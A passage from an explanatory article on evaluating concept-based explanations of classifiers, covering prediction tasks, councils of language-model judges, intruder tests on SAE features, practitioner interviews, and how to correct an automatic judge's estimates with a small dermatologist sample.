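An odd-one-out question about only what is visible would also miss this fault, as with "wiring" in the chest x-rays. But if an explanation named a concept such as "gravel", nobody would have to infer the model's reliance on it from five photographs, so a follow-up question about which concepts should matter would be more likely to expose the fault.

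### Predicting what the model will do

In a prediction task, someone studies a model's explanations and then predicts the model's output on new inputs. These answers can also be checked, by comparing them with the model's actual output. The task tests whether the explanations convey how the model behaves.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, gave this task to language models. They explained text classifiers, including one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The test has three phases:

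1. The language model reads a description of the task, with the concepts that matter for each class. "Surgeon", for example, may depend on "surgery" and "hospital".
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without explanations.

The last phase leaves out explanations because they would reveal the output. If the explanation of a new text shows that "surgery" counted strongly, anyone can guess that the output is "surgeon".

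Poché and colleagues tested 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt, which cost about $7 in total with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracies from different datasets aren't comparable, so they treated each combination of conditions as a ballot that ranks the explanation methods. One method beats another if it wins more of the ballots on which both appear, with ties counting half, and methods are ranked by how many rivals they beat. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind *CRAFT*, ranked first overall.

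A good score is meaningful only when compared with the score obtained without explanations. Suppose a model tells melanoma from harmless moles correctly 90% of the time and a dermatologist does so 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, her own diagnosis matches the model's output on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of lesions without any explanation. A language model that recognises a surgeon's biography can likewise often predict a classifier's output without an explanation.

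Prediction tasks can reveal a shortcut that an odd-one-out test can't. If the explanations show that the endoscopy model from the previous section counts instruments, such as tubes, towards "normal", a doctor can predict that it will overlook a polyp in a picture with a tube. If the explanations leave out the instruments, the doctor will be bad at predicting the model's output for such pictures. This affects the score only if enough of the test images contain tubes.

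A concept with the wrong name can pass the same test. If the model labels blue ink "purpura", someone who sees enough examples can still learn that inked lesions get the output "malignant" and predict well. An odd-one-out question can reveal the wrong name, so the two tests complement each other. But prediction takes a lot of experts' time, because each of them has to learn how the model behaves before giving a usable answer. Poché and colleagues say that language models don't replace human studies here, but they see their results as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth running.

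### Language models as judges

Karadag and colleagues used their 2,700 human votes to check a council of five small multimodal models, which read both images and text. Each model sees the image, the correct class, the predicted class and up to five concepts with their weights, and scores the explanation from 1 to 9. If $s_j$ is the score from model $j$, the council's score is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j - 5}{40}$$

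which runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give 0.70.

On images where people clearly preferred one explanation in every pair, the council agreed with 70.7% of their preferences, against 50% by chance. With ties included, it agreed with 56.9%, against 34.9% by chance. A single person's vote matched the majority in 79.5% of the pairs that had a clear winner, but this is somewhat inflated because the majority includes that person's own vote. The council therefore probably agrees with the majority somewhat less often than one more student would.

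The summed score may agree less well with people on new data, because Karadag and colleagues chose it from 21 combinations of judges and scales for its agreement with these same votes. Its lead over the best single model (63.3%) may also come partly from having fewer ties. A tie counts as wrong when people had a clear preference, and the sum of five scores is less likely to tie than a single score. With ties included, the best single model was slightly ahead, at 57.5%. Agreement rose to 83% on images where the human votes were unanimous, but the reported percentages suggest that there were only about eight to twelve such images.

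The council judges whether the concepts are relevant to the predicted class, which its instructions supply. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether the concepts are present, because a list of typical sparrow features could score well for a sparrow seen from behind, even if half of them aren't visible.

The council's scores reflect more than accuracy, however. The model that was most accurate on everyday objects, at 84.1%, had the lowest explanation score, 0.37.

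Karadag and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two explanations was better. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Anyone who gives odd-one-out questions to a language model should therefore ask each question several times with the options in different orders.

Wittenmayer and colleagues gave a language model a task much closer to the expert's. For each image, GPT-5-mini decided whether each of the ten highest-scoring concepts was present. Their model's concepts did far better than concepts drawn at random. Judging every concept separately can reveal several false ones in the same list, whereas an odd-one-out answer can identify at most one. An expert would have to make ten judgements per image, but for a language model the extra work is negligible.

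Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave a language model an intruder task and did the same task themselves. They studied features inside small language models, where each feature responds to certain pieces of text. Each question shows four short texts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't. Across 105 features, they found the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. On texts that activated the feature most strongly, they found it 78% of the time, which shows how much better a concept looks when a test uses only the strongest examples.

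Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, ranked the features much as Paulo and Belrose did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This shows that the model can tell clearer features from less clear ones, but not that it is as accurate as a person. If it found the intruder 20 percentage points less often than a person did for every feature, the correlation would still be perfect. Paulo and Belrose's scores were mostly higher than the model's. The study also used an example-intruder task on text, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a language model can check a list of concepts against an image.

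Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built an automatic measure that uses a separate vision network, rather than a language model, to compare the highlighted regions of a concept's images. Its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the ratings of each of the 38 volunteers, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. Like the ratings, the measure captures clarity rather than whether an explanation is right.

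### What practitioners say about automatic scores

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about evaluating explanations written by AI models. The five who worked at large technology companies said automated judges were almost always their default, because human annotation takes too long. One participant said the biggest problem was "making sense of the score", and another called some metrics subjective and vague. A low score alone doesn't show whether the explanation is bad or the judge misread the image.

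Hossain and colleagues built a tool that displays three scores together with the evidence for each, for models that answer questions about images:

- Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.
- Concept attribution is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

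An explanation that makes two true claims but omits the decisive one gets a full score for visual fidelity, so the evaluation also includes concept attribution. An odd-one-out question also fails to detect such omissions. In one study, 16 researchers and practitioners found more problematic cases with the tool being tested than with a spreadsheet-like display.

One of the nine interviewees said they trust a score when it matches their own judgement. This is a reasonable way to catch a judge's obvious mistakes, but not the ones the person shares. Someone who doesn't mind that a model relies on the background, like most of Müller and Klausing's participants, won't object if the judge's scores don't penalize it. An associate professor among the interviewees described a more systematic approach, which is to collect human annotations for a small part of the data and compare them with the automatic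 scores.

### From everyday images to specialist ones

The people in these comparisons were mostly students, volunteers and the researchers. Even on bird photographs, CBX-Bench compared its council's judgments with those of students, not ornithologists. The council agreed with 68.5% of the students' preferences on birds, 68.8% on everyday objects and 75.3% on scenes, but each figure seems to be based on fewer than 40 images, too few to tell whether birds are harder. A judge that agrees with students about birds may also share their gaps in knowledge.

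Agreement between people and language-model judges on everyday images probably doesn't carry over fully to medical ones. A truck in the explanation of a turtle is an obvious mistake to both, but a false "atypical pigment network" in the explanation of a melanoma is what a textbook would lead a reader to expect. The AI models in CaseScope did much better than chance on statements about tissue images they weren't shown, relying only on which findings usually occur together. A judge that relies on such associations could agree with dermatologists on most lesions and still accept the false concepts, because those are often typical of the diagnosis.

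A small expert sample can test this, provided that it looks at the right number. Suppose a dermatologist and a language-model judge each check the same 200 listed concepts against the photographs:

| | Judge says present | Judge says absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist says present | 164 | 4 |
| Dermatologist says absent | 18 | 14 |

The language-model judge and the dermatologist agree on 178 of the 200 concepts (89%), but a judge that called every concept present would agree on 84%. Of the 32 concepts that the dermatologist rejected, the judge rejected only 14 (44%, with a Wilson interval from about 28% to 61%). A fair test would compare this rate with a second dermatologist's. If she rejects 26 of the same 32, the judge isn't an adequate replacement for finding false concepts. The judge should also repeat the task without the photographs, as in the control for experts.

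At the crowdworkers' pace of 15 seconds per answer, 200 concepts take 50 minutes. Dermatologists would probably need longer, but two of them could finish in a morning.

Even a mediocre judge can help to estimate how many listed concepts are right. The tester lets it check all $N$ concepts and uses a random sample of $n$, which the expert also checks, to correct it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (E_i - J_i)$$

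$J_i$ is 1 if the judge marks concept $i$ as present and 0 otherwise, and $E_i$ is the same for the expert. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 5,000 concepts. In the sample above, it accepted 91% and the dermatologist accepted 84%, so the corrected estimate is 90 − (91 − 84) = 83%.

The language model's 5,000 judgements add little precision unless the model nearly always agrees with the expert. Here, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the dermatologist's 200 answers alone. If the model and the dermatologist had disagreed on only 3% of the concepts instead of 11%, the margin would have been about 2.5 points.

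The correction also applies only to images like those in the sample. If the 200 concepts came from photographs of light skin, the tester would need another sample to find out how often the judge misses redness on dark skin.
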